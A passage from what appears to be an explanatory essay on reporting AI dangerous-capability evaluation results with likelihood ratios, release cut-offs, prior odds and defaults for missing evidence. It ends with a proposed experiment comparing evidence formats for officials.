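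This arrangement still has a sharp cut-off, but a small error near it does little harm. At a ratio of 0.09, releasing and delaying have the same expected loss. At 0.10, the expected loss from releasing is only about 11% higher than from delaying. An arbitrary pass mark does not limit the harm from small errors in this way.

The cut-off cannot stay fixed, though, because the prior probability that a new model is dangerous will probably rise as models improve. If it rose from 10% to 50%, the cut-off for general access should fall from 0.09 to 0.01. A body that kept using 0.09 would become too lenient. The body therefore has to set new prior odds for each model, which brings back the argument about priors, but before anyone knows the result.

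The rules also need a default for when the evaluators cannot produce a defensible ratio. If missing data counted in favour of release, a developer would have a reason not to collect any. A safer default would be to require the same safeguards as for a model that has the capability. Evaluators who know the cut-off may also feel pressure to report a ratio just below it, which is another reason for someone other than the developer to choose and pay them.

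The experiments all used forensic or medical evidence, so they do not show which format would lead to the best decisions about AI. Gekker and colleagues offer their advice as practitioners and say that testing it experimentally would be valuable. A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give officials and company directors the same invented test results as a verdict, a verbal rating, a likelihood ratio or a set of counts. They would also tell them the prior odds and the losses from each kind of mistake, then add up the losses from their decisions. The invented results should include some weak evidence of danger, because jurors most often changed their beliefs in the wrong direction when the evidence was weak.
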